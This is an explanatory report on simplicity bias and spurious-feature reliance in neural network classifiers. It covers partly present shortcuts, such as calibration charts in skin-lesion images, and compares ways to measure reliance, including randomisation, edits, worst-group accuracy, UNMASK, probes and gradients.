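# Simplicity bias and reliance on spurious features that are present in only some training samples

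## What it means for a feature to be partly present

A neural network that classifies images can often use more than one feature to predict the right label. Trucks and planes differ in shape, but if most trucks in a dataset are on grey tarmac and most planes are in blue sky, colour alone will separate nearly all the images. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use features that need only a simple decision rule, such as colour, even when other features predict the label as well or better. This bias is easiest to study when the simple feature appears in every training image and always agrees with the label. In real datasets, the simple feature is usually missing from some images or matches the wrong label in some, so a network that used only that feature would misclassify part of its training data.

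Photographs of skin lesions are a well-documented example. Researchers use a large archive of them, published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), to train networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, worked with 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from this archive. A colour calibration chart, which looks like a coloured elliptical sticker and has nothing to do with the disease, appears in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones.

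Nauta and colleagues took VGG16, a standard image network pretrained on other images, and trained only its final layers on the lesions. When they painted the charts out of benign test images and filled the gap with generated skin, specificity (the share of benign images that the network labels benign) fell from 0.999 to 0.788. When they pasted charts into malignant test images, sensitivity (the share of malignant images that the network labels malignant) fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Only part of the second drop comes from the correlation in the training data. A network retrained on images without charts also lost sensitivity when charts were added, falling from 0.839 to 0.512, perhaps because its training images contained no such object. By that comparison, the learned association accounts for roughly half of the drop.

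The same network still classified most of the benign images correctly once the chart was gone, so it was also using something else. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, had trained VGG16 on the same archive in much the same way, once with the chart images and once without them. On test images that contained no chart, the two networks scored 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of malignant above benign, so relying on the chart had lowered the first network's score very little. But both teams froze the early layers, so the features needed to describe a lesion were in place before training began. The case shows that a network can rely on a feature that more than half of the benign images lack, but not whether a network trained from scratch would have learned about lesions too.

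A model does not always learn to rely on a partly present feature. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found a copyright tag in about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used image benchmark. An older kind of classifier, which feeds summary statistics of small image regions to a linear rule, depended on the tag. It stopped recognising a horse picture when the tag was removed, and classified a sports car as a horse when the tag was added. A pretrained deep network fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC images barely reacted to the tag. The two had almost the same average precision on horses (80.5 and 81.6%), so their benchmark scores did not reveal the difference. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the network's behaviour to its earlier training on a far larger collection that included zebras and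 sorrel horses. Deep networks can still respond to the tag, however. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep network was trained to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary pictures, and on some of the images its highest scores fell on the tag.

### Features, and what makes one simple

A feature is any property of the input that carries information about the label. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) models each input as x = Φ(x_core, x_spurious), where the label depends only on x_core. A core feature therefore determines the label and still predicts it after deployment, while a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A sample has no spurious feature when x_spurious is zero, and the presence rate, p, is the probability that x_spurious is not zero.

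Simplicity and spuriousness are separate properties of a feature. Colour, for example, is a core feature for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. If a feature is a single number, with one class above zero and the other below, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, the rule needs four cuts, so the feature is more complex. The paper gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour separates them with a nearly linear rule and fails only on polar bears, while shape is nearly always right but needs a complicated rule.

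Reliance is how much the network's output changes when one feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. For example, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a commercial network on photographs of the same 130 lesions with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Specificity fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it. Decodability, by contrast, is how well a simple classifier can read a feature from the network's internal activations, whether or not the network uses it. A feature can be highly decodable even when the network relies on it very little, and much disagreement comes from treating the two quantities as one.

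A network may rely on a spurious feature for reasons other than simplicity bias. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) collect several in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*. The core feature may predict the label only partly, for instance because it is noisy, so the spurious feature adds information. Or the spurious feature may occur in most samples, so using it lowers the training error regardless of how simple it is. It therefore helps to distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it.

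### Training on cross-entropy loss

Training changes the network's weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Take two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. The network produces one number f, which is the log-odds of +1, that is, the natural logarithm of P(+1)/P(−1). The cross-entropy loss on a sample is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which works out as

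ln(1 + e^(−yf)).

An output of 0 means even odds and gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the model puts log-odds of 3 on an answer, the loss is about 0.05 when that answer is correct and about 3.05 when it is wrong.

Gradient descent computes how the average loss would respond to a small change in each weight, takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in common use, estimates that direction from a small random batch of samples at each step. The loss never quite reaches zero, so putting more weight on a feature that is never wrong always lowers it a little further, though by less and less. A sample's influence on the next step is proportional to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 at even odds and about 0.05 when the log-odds of the correct label are 3. The next step therefore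 depends mostly on the samples that the network fits badly.

### Four ways of being partly present

A feature is partly present when only some of the samples contain it. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) added a small star to the corner of 1,000 pictures, gold for trucks and black for planes, and found that the network relied on the star alone. Every picture in their data has a star. If the star were removed from a random tenth of the pictures, the fraction containing it, p, would be 0.9, and the corner of the remaining tenth would give no hint of the label.

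The lesion charts are an asymmetric case of this, because they appear only in benign images, so the absence of a chart is some evidence of malignancy. Malignant images make up 11.5% of the archive as Nauta and colleagues used it, but 19.5% of the images without a chart. A network that uses the chart may therefore be more likely to classify a lesion without one as malignant, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that standard training does reduce accuracy on benign images without charts.

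A feature may instead conflict with the label in some samples. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs, the vast majority of waterbirds appear against water, and the rest appear against land, where the background points to the wrong label. Shah and colleagues' polar bear is also a conflicting sample. The share of conflicting samples is λ. A feature can be absent from some samples and conflict with the label in others. Nauta and colleagues note that ruler markings appear more often beside malignant lesions, but most images have no ruler, and a ruler sometimes appears next to a benign lesion.

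A feature can also be present in every sample, and never wrong, but only narrow down the label. Suppose someone prints the digits 0 to 4 in red and 5 to 9 in green. Colour then cuts the ten possible labels to five. A model that uses only colour gets 20% accuracy, and its loss can't go below ln 5 ≈ 1.61, compared with ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for blind guessing. The model needs shape as well to identify any of the digits, so no particular group of samples is left over.

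Finally, a dataset may hold several features that are each missing from some samples, as the horse photographs do. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the older classifier's decisions, they found that it relied on the tag in some pictures, a horse and rider in others, and wooden hurdles in others. The accuracy that such features allow depends heavily on how much they overlap. If two features each have a presence rate of 0.9 and go missing independently, only 1% of the samples lack both, and a network that used both would reach 99.5% accuracy without any other feature.

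### Absence and conflict at the same accuracy

A feature that is sometimes missing is imperfect in a different way from one that is sometimes wrong. The star pictures illustrate the difference, assuming equal numbers of trucks and planes.

If the star is missing from a random 10% of pictures, a rule that goes by the star is right on the other 90% and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, where p is the share of pictures with a star, which gives 95%. If instead every picture has a star but a share λ = 5% of the stars are the wrong colour, the same rule is right with probability 1 − λ, again 95%. The best accuracy for Shah and colleagues' noisy version of their simple feature follows the same formula as in the missing-star case, but their p is the share of samples *without* a clear signal, so the formula becomes 1 − p/2.

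The two datasets also have the same average product of star and label. If we code a gold star as +1, a black star as −1, a missing star as 0, trucks as +1 and planes as −1, this average is p = 0.9 under absence and 1 − 2λ = 0.9 under conflict. The correlation coefficient differs slightly, at √p ≈ 0.95 under absence and 0.9 under conflict, because the zeros reduce the spread of the star's values.

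| Using the star alone | Missing from 10% | Wrong colour on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Average product with the label | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Log-odds that a visible star supports | no upper limit | ln 19 ≈ 2.9 |
| Lowest possible average loss | 0.069 | 0.199 |

If the star is never wrong when visible, the network can keep increasing the star's weight indefinitely, and the loss approaches 0.1 × ln 2, which comes entirely from the 10% of pictures without a star. If the star is wrong 5% of the time, the loss is lowest when the network treats it as evidence with odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of ln 19. Beyond that point, increasing the weight adds more loss on the 5% than it removes on the other 95%.

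Absence and conflict also differ in the training signal that remains after the network has learned the star. Under absence, once the star alone gives log-odds of 5, the tenth of the pictures without a star supplies about 89% of the total influence on the next step. Under conflict, at the best setting of the star's weight, the few pictures whose star disagrees with the label have an influence of 0.95 each, and the many ordinary ones have 0.05 each, so the two groups' effects on the star's weight cancel exactly. Their effects on shape add up, because shape agrees with the label in both groups, and the average is 0.095 per picture. Under absence, this average approaches 0.05. Conflict therefore leaves nearly twice the push towards shape, provided that the network can detect shape at all.

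But conflict also makes the task harder. The slightest evidence from shape is enough to label a bare picture correctly, but on a picture with the wrong star, the evidence from shape has to outweigh log-odds of 2.9 in the other direction. It isn't obvious from the arithmetic which dataset should lead a network to learn more about shape, and an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

Absence and conflict coincide when the experimenter gives the 10% of pictures a star of random colour instead of no star. Half of those stars match the label by chance and the other half are wrong. The network cannot distinguish the random stars from the rest, so the result is conflict at λ = 0.05. "Uninformative in 10% of samples" can therefore describe either a dataset in which those pictures have no star or one in which their stars have random colours.

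### The samples left over

A network can also lower the remaining loss without learning shape, by memorising individual training samples. This means fitting them through details peculiar to each one instead of through a feature that generalises. Large networks can fit even random labels this way. In a training set of 50,000 pictures, the network would have to memorise 5,000 pictures without a star, or 2,500 with the wrong star. Either way, it could reach 100% accuracy on the training data, as could a network that had learned shape. On new pictures without a star, the memorising network would get about half right, while the network that had learned shape would get nearly all of them right.

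When the simple feature cannot fit every sample, does the network learn another feature or memorise the remaining samples? One answer, stated in its most extreme form by Shah and colleagues, is that networks use only the simplest feature, even where more complex ones predict better. Another is that networks learn the other features but give them too little weight in their final layers, a hypothesis that Sreekumar and Boddeti trace to work by Kirichenko, Izmailov and their colleagues. The third is that networks learn only as many features as the data require, so they stop at the simple feature when it fits every sample and learn another when enough samples lack it.

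## How reliance on a feature is measured

The three answers concern two quantities, reliance and decodability. The view that networks use only the simplest feature is mainly about reliance, while the view that they learn the other features but underuse them is about both.

A feature can be decodable from a network's last hidden layer without affecting the output, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose one unit in that layer encodes colour, another encodes shape, and the shape unit has an output weight of zero. A classifier fitted to the layer would recover shape perfectly, although changing the shape would never change the output. For the reverse case, suppose the label depends on whether two features, a and b, match. Each is +1 or −1 at random, and the layer holds only their product. Flipping a always flips the output, but no classifier can predict a from the product better than chance.

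Something like the zero-weight case occurs in real networks. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo et al., 2026) cites earlier work for the point that shape can stay encoded in a network's intermediate layers even when it does not determine the output.

It helps to try each measure on the same small network. In an example of this report's own, the label y is +1 or −1 equally often. A core feature c always equals y. A spurious feature s equals y in a random 90% of samples and is 0, meaning absent, in the rest. The network computes the score

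f = 0.3c + 0.7s

and predicts the sign of f. The score is y when s is present and 0.3y when it is absent, so ordinary accuracy is 100%.

### Randomising a feature

Shah and colleagues define reliance through random replacement. Let S be a set of input coordinates, such as the pixels of a star, and let S^c be all the others. They take a sample, keep its label and its S^c, and replace its S with a random draw from the values that S takes across the dataset. S now has the same spread of values as before but no longer predicts the label. The share of these altered samples that the network classifies correctly is the S-randomised accuracy:

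E[1{f(random x^S, original x^(S^c)) = y}].

They also compute a randomised AUC, which in their paper is the area under the precision-recall curve. They draw this curve by ranking the samples by score and moving a cutoff down the list. At each cutoff, recall is the share of all positive samples that lie above it, and precision is the share of samples above it that are positive. With balanced classes, a perfect ranking has an area of 1 and an uninformative one has an area of 0.5.

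A model relies exclusively on S only if randomising S lowers its accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and randomising S^c leaves both unchanged. One of these results alone is not enough. For the network that uses the product of a and b, randomising a lowers accuracy to 50%, but so does randomising b, so the network does not rely exclusively on a.

In the worked example, when s is randomised, it agrees with the label in 45% of samples, contradicts it in 45%, and is absent in 10%. The network is wrong only where s contradicts the label, because the score there is −0.4y, so its accuracy is 55%. When c is randomised instead, the network is still right on the 90% of samples that contain s and on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 95%.

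The network uses c to classify every sample without s, even though those two figures suggest that it relies almost entirely on s. Randomising c can only change predictions in the tenth of samples without s, and a random c is right half of the time, so accuracy could fall by at most 5 points, which is how much it fell. As long as s outweighs c, the largest possible fall is (1 − p)/2, where p is the presence rate. Anyone judging whether a small fall is negligible should compare it with that limit.

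The 55% also needs unpacking. If the feature goes missing at random and the classes are balanced, then

accuracy with s randomised = (p/2) × A_agree + (p/2) × A_conflict + (1 − p) × A_absent,

where each A is the accuracy on samples in which s agrees with the label, conflicts with it, or is absent. In the example, this is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.10 × 1. When p is close to 1, the absent samples hardly affect the total, even if they are the ones of interest.

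The AUC leads to a different conclusion because it uses the whole score instead of only its sign. With s randomised, the AUC in the example is about 0.80, well above the 0.5 that exclusive reliance on s would require. Flipping c changes the score by 0.6 in every sample, including those where it cannot change the prediction. Shah and colleagues' full set of conditions therefore leads to the right conclusion here, and the mistake comes from using only the accuracies and rounding them.

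Random replacement requires features that the experimenter can swap without altering the rest of the image. This is easy when each image is a digit stacked on a photograph, as in one of Shah and colleagues' datasets. It is much harder for the shape and texture of a truck, which share the same pixels. The swaps also produce combinations that were absent from the training data, so the network's output on them is an extrapolation.

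### Editing one sample at a time

Yang and colleagues add a spurious pattern to each test image and compare the network's output before and after. If P_k(x) is the probability that the network gives to class k, the class that goes with the pattern in training, their spurious score is the share of test images for which

P_k(x with the pattern) − P_k(x) > ε.

The threshold ε, which keeps numerical noise out of the count, is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten digits. The measure counts images instead of averaging the rise because an average might scale in ways that are hard to interpret.

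This measure suits a feature that is absent from most samples, because the unedited image already serves as the comparison. But it depends on how confident the network is. Suppose the score f in the worked example is the log-odds of +1, and s = +1 is added to test samples that had no s. A negative sample goes from −0.3 to +0.4, so its probability of +1 rises from 0.43 to 0.60. The prediction flips, but the rise of 0.17 is below the two-class threshold of 0.5, so the spurious score is 0. If every weight were ten times larger, the network would make the same predictions, but the probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.98 and the spurious score would be 50%.

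An image cannot count toward the score if the network already gives class k a probability above 1 − ε, so a confident network on ten equally common classes can't score much above 90%. The score also needs a baseline from a network trained without the pattern, because an unfamiliar patch may shift the output for reasons unrelated to the training correlation. For example, the lesion network lost sensitivity to pasted charts without having trained on any.

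One can also look for the most damaging edit to each sample. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, define robust error as

E[max over s′ of loss(y, M(z, s′))],

where M is the model, z stands for the core features and s′ runs over every value that the spurious feature can take. The gap between robust and ordinary error shows how much harm the spurious feature could do. In the worked example, ordinary error is 0% and robust error is 100%, because some value of s breaks every prediction. A network that used s and nothing else would also have a robust error of 100%, so this measure gives no information about whether c contributes.

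Deleting a feature from the training data, retraining, and measuring the drop in accuracy is a poor test of reliance on that feature, because retraining can also change the weights on other features. Khani and Liang's work shows this. In their smallest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training sample has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Among linear models that fit this sample, they take the one with the smallest weights. That model puts a weight of 1 on both z₁ and s when s is available, and a weight of 2 on z₁ when it is not.

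Retraining therefore removes the feature but also doubles the model's use of z₁. On new data, the original model behaves as though it gave z₂ a weight of α, which may be closer to the true value of 2 than the retrained model's weight of 0. Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. On photographs of celebrities, Khani and Liang found that removing hair colour made the model less robust to whether the person wore earrings.

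### Sorting test samples by the feature

If the test set contains samples with and without the simple feature, no samples need to be edited. Accuracy on the samples without it directly shows whether the network can classify without the feature. These samples must not come from the training set, because a network can score well on training images by memorising them. In the worked example, this accuracy is 100%.

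The measure is harder to interpret when the feature's absence helps predict the label, as with the calibration charts, because a network can then gain some accuracy on samples without the feature from that absence alone. Samples that naturally lack the feature may also differ from the others in lighting, source or difficulty. Painting the feature out of an image avoids these differences but may leave visible traces.

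Accuracy on samples where the two features conflict shows which one the network relies on more. In the example it is 0%, because 0.7 outweighs 0.3. A network with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would also score 0%, so this accuracy doesn't show how much more the network relies on one feature than the other.

Worst-group accuracy combines these comparisons. The experimenter divides the test samples by label and by value of the spurious feature, computes accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest. This can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the average. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that a standard BERT text classifier has 92.6% average accuracy on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, but only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups. Each group combines one of two labels with one of eight demographic identities.

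Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups the test set contains. A test set drawn like the training data in the worked example has no conflicting samples, so the worst group scores 100%. If the experimenter adds conflicting samples, the worst group scores 0% with the same network. A group may also score badly because its samples are hard, with no spurious feature involved. Small groups also add noise. With 50 samples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is almost 6 points, and taking the lowest of several noisy figures makes the result look worse than it is.

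### The UNMASK test for text

In text, a spurious feature may be a single word. Ravuru and Srivastava's main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training set they use, the word "never" multiplies the odds of the label "contradiction" by 2.86. This figure describes the data, and a classifier trained on that data may or may not use the word.

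UNMASK has a language model propose such cues, each as a short program that returns true or false for any text. After statistical filtering, it compares two rates for each cue. Let k be the label that the cue goes with:

r_present = P(prediction is k, given that the cue is present and the true label is not k)

r_absent = P(prediction is k, given that the cue is absent).

If the classifier relies on "never", it should wrongly predict contradiction more often when the word is present than when it is absent. UNMASK keeps a cue only if r_present, the rate of such errors when the cue is present, is significantly higher than the rate when it is absent.

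This comparison needs conflicting samples. When a feature is sometimes absent but never wrong, as in the worked example, the group used to compute r_present is empty and the test cannot be run. The test is also more likely to miss a cue that the classifier uses if the control group contains both labels. Suppose someone adds conflicting samples to the example and takes k = +1. Then r_present is 100%, and r_absent is 0% if the control group contains only negative samples, but 50% if it contains both labels, because the network correctly predicts +1 for the positive ones.

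Even a clear difference could have another cause, since sentences with "never" may resemble contradictions in other ways. UNMASK therefore has a language model rewrite each text so that the cue disappears and the correct label stays the same, and then measures

Δp = P(k, edited text) − P(k, original text).

A cue passes if the average Δp is clearly negative. Of ten cues from the inference data, nine passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining. The cue that failed for both models was "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of contradiction were ten times higher when it was present. A strong correlation in the data is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the cue.

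In an audit of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When several cues occur in one text, UNMASK by default removes them together, so Δp is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on film reviews, where none of the 13 sentiment cues they could test passed. They consider this result correct because sentiment words are what the task is about. But an edit that removes one negative word and keeps the review negative presumably leaves or adds other negative wording. The result shows that the classifier does not depend on those particular words, but it may still rely heavily on sentiment vocabulary as a whole.

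### Shape and texture in photographs

Shape and texture are present in almost every photograph, so researchers cannot simply sort images by whether they contain them. The best-known alternative is the cue-conflict test by Geirhos and colleagues, which uses software to repaint the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examine the 1,280 images in this benchmark and its usual score,

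shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape and n_texture count the images that the network labels by shape and by texture.

The shape bias ratio doesn't measure how often the network recognises the shape or the texture. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. The usual scoring also counts only labels on a short list. If a network's top three guesses for an image are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit is not on the list, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that when all labels were available, convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images, identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so they recognised neither in most images.

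Kim and colleagues' replacement benchmark uses cleaner images of each cue and scores shape and texture separately. Sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label for that cue among all the network's outputs, so first place counts 1 and tenth place counts 0.1. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the preference for texture is 0.77 on the old benchmark and 0.49 on the new one, which means no preference.

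The two benchmarks also disagree when researchers store a network's weights at lower and lower precision. The old benchmark shows a rising preference for shape, while the new one shows falling sensitivity to both cues. The new benchmark's result is more plausible for a network that is losing accuracy. However, Kim and colleagues validate their benchmark partly by checking whether its results match what they expected from each training method. They also chose ten categories for shape and ten others for texture, so a gap between the two scores may partly reflect which categories are easier.

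Both benchmarks measure how a network responds to artificial images. Reliance on features in ordinary photographs can be tested by weakening one feature at a time. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture by smoothing fine detail, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. They then measured accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

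| Share of accuracy kept | Shape disrupted (6 × 6 grid) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. But the accuracy a network loses after an edit depends on both how much information the edit removed and how much the network relied on that information. Their own checks suggest that the edits removed unequal amounts, since by their measures of image structure, smoothing left about 52% of the texture and shuffling left about 18% of the shape.

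Jiang and colleagues tried to put such edits on a common scale. They describe every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then

1 − J_edited / J_clean.

When blurring and shape distortion damaged the images equally, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

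The matching may not have caused the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used different edits. They used a stronger kind of blur for texture and a smooth warping of the image instead of the shuffled grid. In their pilot, before any matching, the five networks already kept 68.3% of their accuracy on average under blur and 72.3% under warping, so the choice of edit accounts for at least part of the difference. Blurring also weakens outlines, so some of the accuracy loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from shape. Suppression is useful for comparing networks under the same edit, as in the columns of the table, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a network relies more on shape or on texture.

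### Probes and input sensitivity

A linear probe measures how well a feature can be linearly decoded from a layer's activations. The experimenter freezes the network, records the layer's activations h(x) for many inputs, and fits a linear classifier w·h(x) + b to predict the feature's value. The classifier's accuracy on new inputs is the measure of decodability. Last-layer retraining also refits a linear layer on frozen activations, but it predicts the label rather than the feature.

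The features must be uncorrelated in the probe's data. Suppose a layer in the worked example held only s. A probe fitted to ordinary samples to predict c could reach 95% by using s and guessing when s is 0. If c and s were independent in the probe's data, it would get 50%. The probe's results must also be compared with those from an untrained network. Shah and colleagues cite work by Hermann and Lampinen in which features were partly decodable before training, so high decodability does not by itself show that the network learned anything.

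Derivatives are a way to measure reliance without choosing a feature in advance. For a network with score f and n samples, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compute the average gradient outer product,

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each input. Each diagonal entry of G is therefore the average squared sensitivity to one input, and for an image these entries show which pixels affect the score most. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that training makes W₁ᵀW₁ proportional to G, where W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights. They prove this for restricted forms of training. In their experiments, the correlation between the two matrices was above 0.97 on four face-classification tasks and about 0.85 on images that join a digit to a photograph.

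For one of their networks, trained to detect lipstick, the map highlighted the eyes, which few people would have thought to test otherwise. Tests then confirmed that the network relied on them. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced test accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%.

In the worked example, the gradient is (0.3, 0.7) for every sample, so the diagonal of G is 0.09 for c and 0.49 for s. Squaring makes s look more than five times as important as c, although its weight is only 2.3 times as large. G would also be the same whether s were absent from 1% of samples or half of them, so it can't be used to tell how many predictions depend on c. Derivatives also describe only the effects of tiny changes. If a network's score is flat near s = 1 and s = −1 but changes steeply in between, its derivative with respect to s is zero at both values,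 even though swapping one for the other reverses the prediction.

### Combining the measures

Several different networks have the same accuracies as the one in the worked example. We call the original network, with f = 0.3c + 0.7s, additive. A switching network uses s when s is present and c when s is absent. A spurious-only network uses s when s is present and guesses when s is absent. We assume all three have a hidden layer that represents both c and s.

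| | Additive | Switching | Spurious-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on absent samples | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy on conflicting samples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy with s randomised | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Accuracy with c randomised | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| AUC with s randomised | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Change in score when c flips and s is present | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
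| Decodability of c | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on new absent samples is the best single test of whether the network has learned to use another feature when the simple one is missing. It separates the spurious-only network from the others by 50 points, whereas accuracy with s randomised separates them by 5. It does not show whether the core feature also affects the output when the simple feature is present. To test that, the experimenter has to change c while keeping s in place and look at the score as well as the predicted label. Conflicting samples then show whether the effect of c is large enough to outweigh s, which matters if the spurious correlation reverses after deployment.

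Decodability is identical for all three networks, so it cannot show how much each one uses c. It matters when reliance on c is low, because it distinguishes a network that never learned the feature from one that learned it but gave it little weight.

The three answers predict different combinations of these results. If networks use only the simplest feature, accuracy on new absent samples should stay near chance even when many training samples lack that feature. If they learn the other features but underuse them, c should be more decodable than in an untrained network even at p = 1, when s fits every training sample. If they learn only as many features as they need to fit the data, that gain in decodability should be missing at p = 1 but appear as p falls, along with accuracy on absent samples. An experiment at a single presence rate can't distinguish the last two answers, because both are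 consistent with a network like the additive one at p = 0.9.

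## The case that networks use only the simplest feature

If networks use only the simplest feature, changing the other features should not change their outputs, even when those features could have raised accuracy. Shah and colleagues tested this on data they constructed. It is hard to show that a network ignored a feature it could have learned from ordinary photographs, because nobody can list all the features in them or say how complex each one is.

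### When every feature predicts the label

Each synthetic input is a list of numbers, usually 50, and each number is a feature that predicts the label perfectly on its own. In a linear feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. In a k-slab feature, the classes alternate in k bands, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. One dataset has a single linear feature and 49 five-slab features. Another has a single five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, which tests whether networks still use only the simplest feature when it isn't linear.

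In a third dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, each image shows a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with cars, and the other pairs the digit 1 with trucks. The digit is meant to be the simple feature.

On the synthetic data, Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Randomising the simplest feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5, which is chance, while randomising all the other features left it at 1.0. The result was the same for a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with one linear feature and 249 complex ones. On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image networks kept an AUC of 1.00 when the photographs were randomised, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were randomised. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

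The distribution of scores also stayed the same when the complex features were random, so these features did not have even a small weight. Shah and colleagues then looked for a single small perturbation that would flip as many predictions as possible when added to every input. On the data with one linear feature, 99.6% of that perturbation fell on the linear feature.

The networks could have learned the slabs, since the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of samples when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature. With the linear feature present, the networks still preferred it under other optimisers, other activation functions, dropout, and initial weights ten times larger or smaller.

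A non-random starting point did make a difference. Shah and colleagues blended the weights of a network that had already learned seven-slab features with random weights, then trained the blend on data that included a linear feature. The network used only the linear feature after training unless the trained weights made up more than half of the blend, in which case it kept some of its reliance on the slabs, though much less than before. Even the unblended network began to use the linear feature. The claim that networks use only the simplest feature therefore applies to training from scratch and may not hold for pretrained networks like the lesion classifiers.

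NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews. One reviewer argued that you can always construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased method fails, so the results matter only if the datasets are realistic. The same reviewer pointed out that the paper assumes digits are simpler than photographs without justifying the assumption. Another lowered their score because the paper claimed to explain failures on real data. These are good reasons not to generalise from the experiments to all networks, but they don't undermine the narrower finding that a network can ignore hundreds of features it could have learned.

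### Why the linear feature comes first

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d coordinates:

- x₁ = y, which is the linear feature;
- x₂ = 0 when y = −1, and +1 or −1 at random when y = +1, which is a three-slab feature;
- x₃ to x_d are random noise.

The network computes f(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), summed over k hidden units. The output weights vⱼ stay fixed at 1/√k or −1/√k, and gradient descent trains the input weights wⱼ from small random values. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once the margin y f(x) reaches 1. The theorem states that after a number of steps that doesn't grow with d, the test error is very probably tiny and the weights of every hidden unit satisfy

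|w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k and |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) log d)).

The weight on the linear feature is thus at least about √d times as large as the weight on the slab feature. The slab weight stays near its random starting size, so the network has barely begun to learn the slab. This is a stronger conclusion than that the network relies little on the slab, because it also concerns what the hidden units represent.

The proof tracks how each sample contributes to the gradient update of each weight. Under the hinge loss, every sample counts equally until its margin reaches 1. On the linear coordinate, all samples' contributions have the same sign, so w₁ⱼ grows by about ηvⱼ/2 per step, where η is the step size. On the slab coordinate, samples with x₂ = +1 and x₂ = −1 contribute with opposite signs. These contributions nearly cancel at the start because each unit responds almost equally to the two groups. After about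 4/η steps, the linear feature alone has brought every sample close to a margin of 1, where the loss and its gradient vanish.

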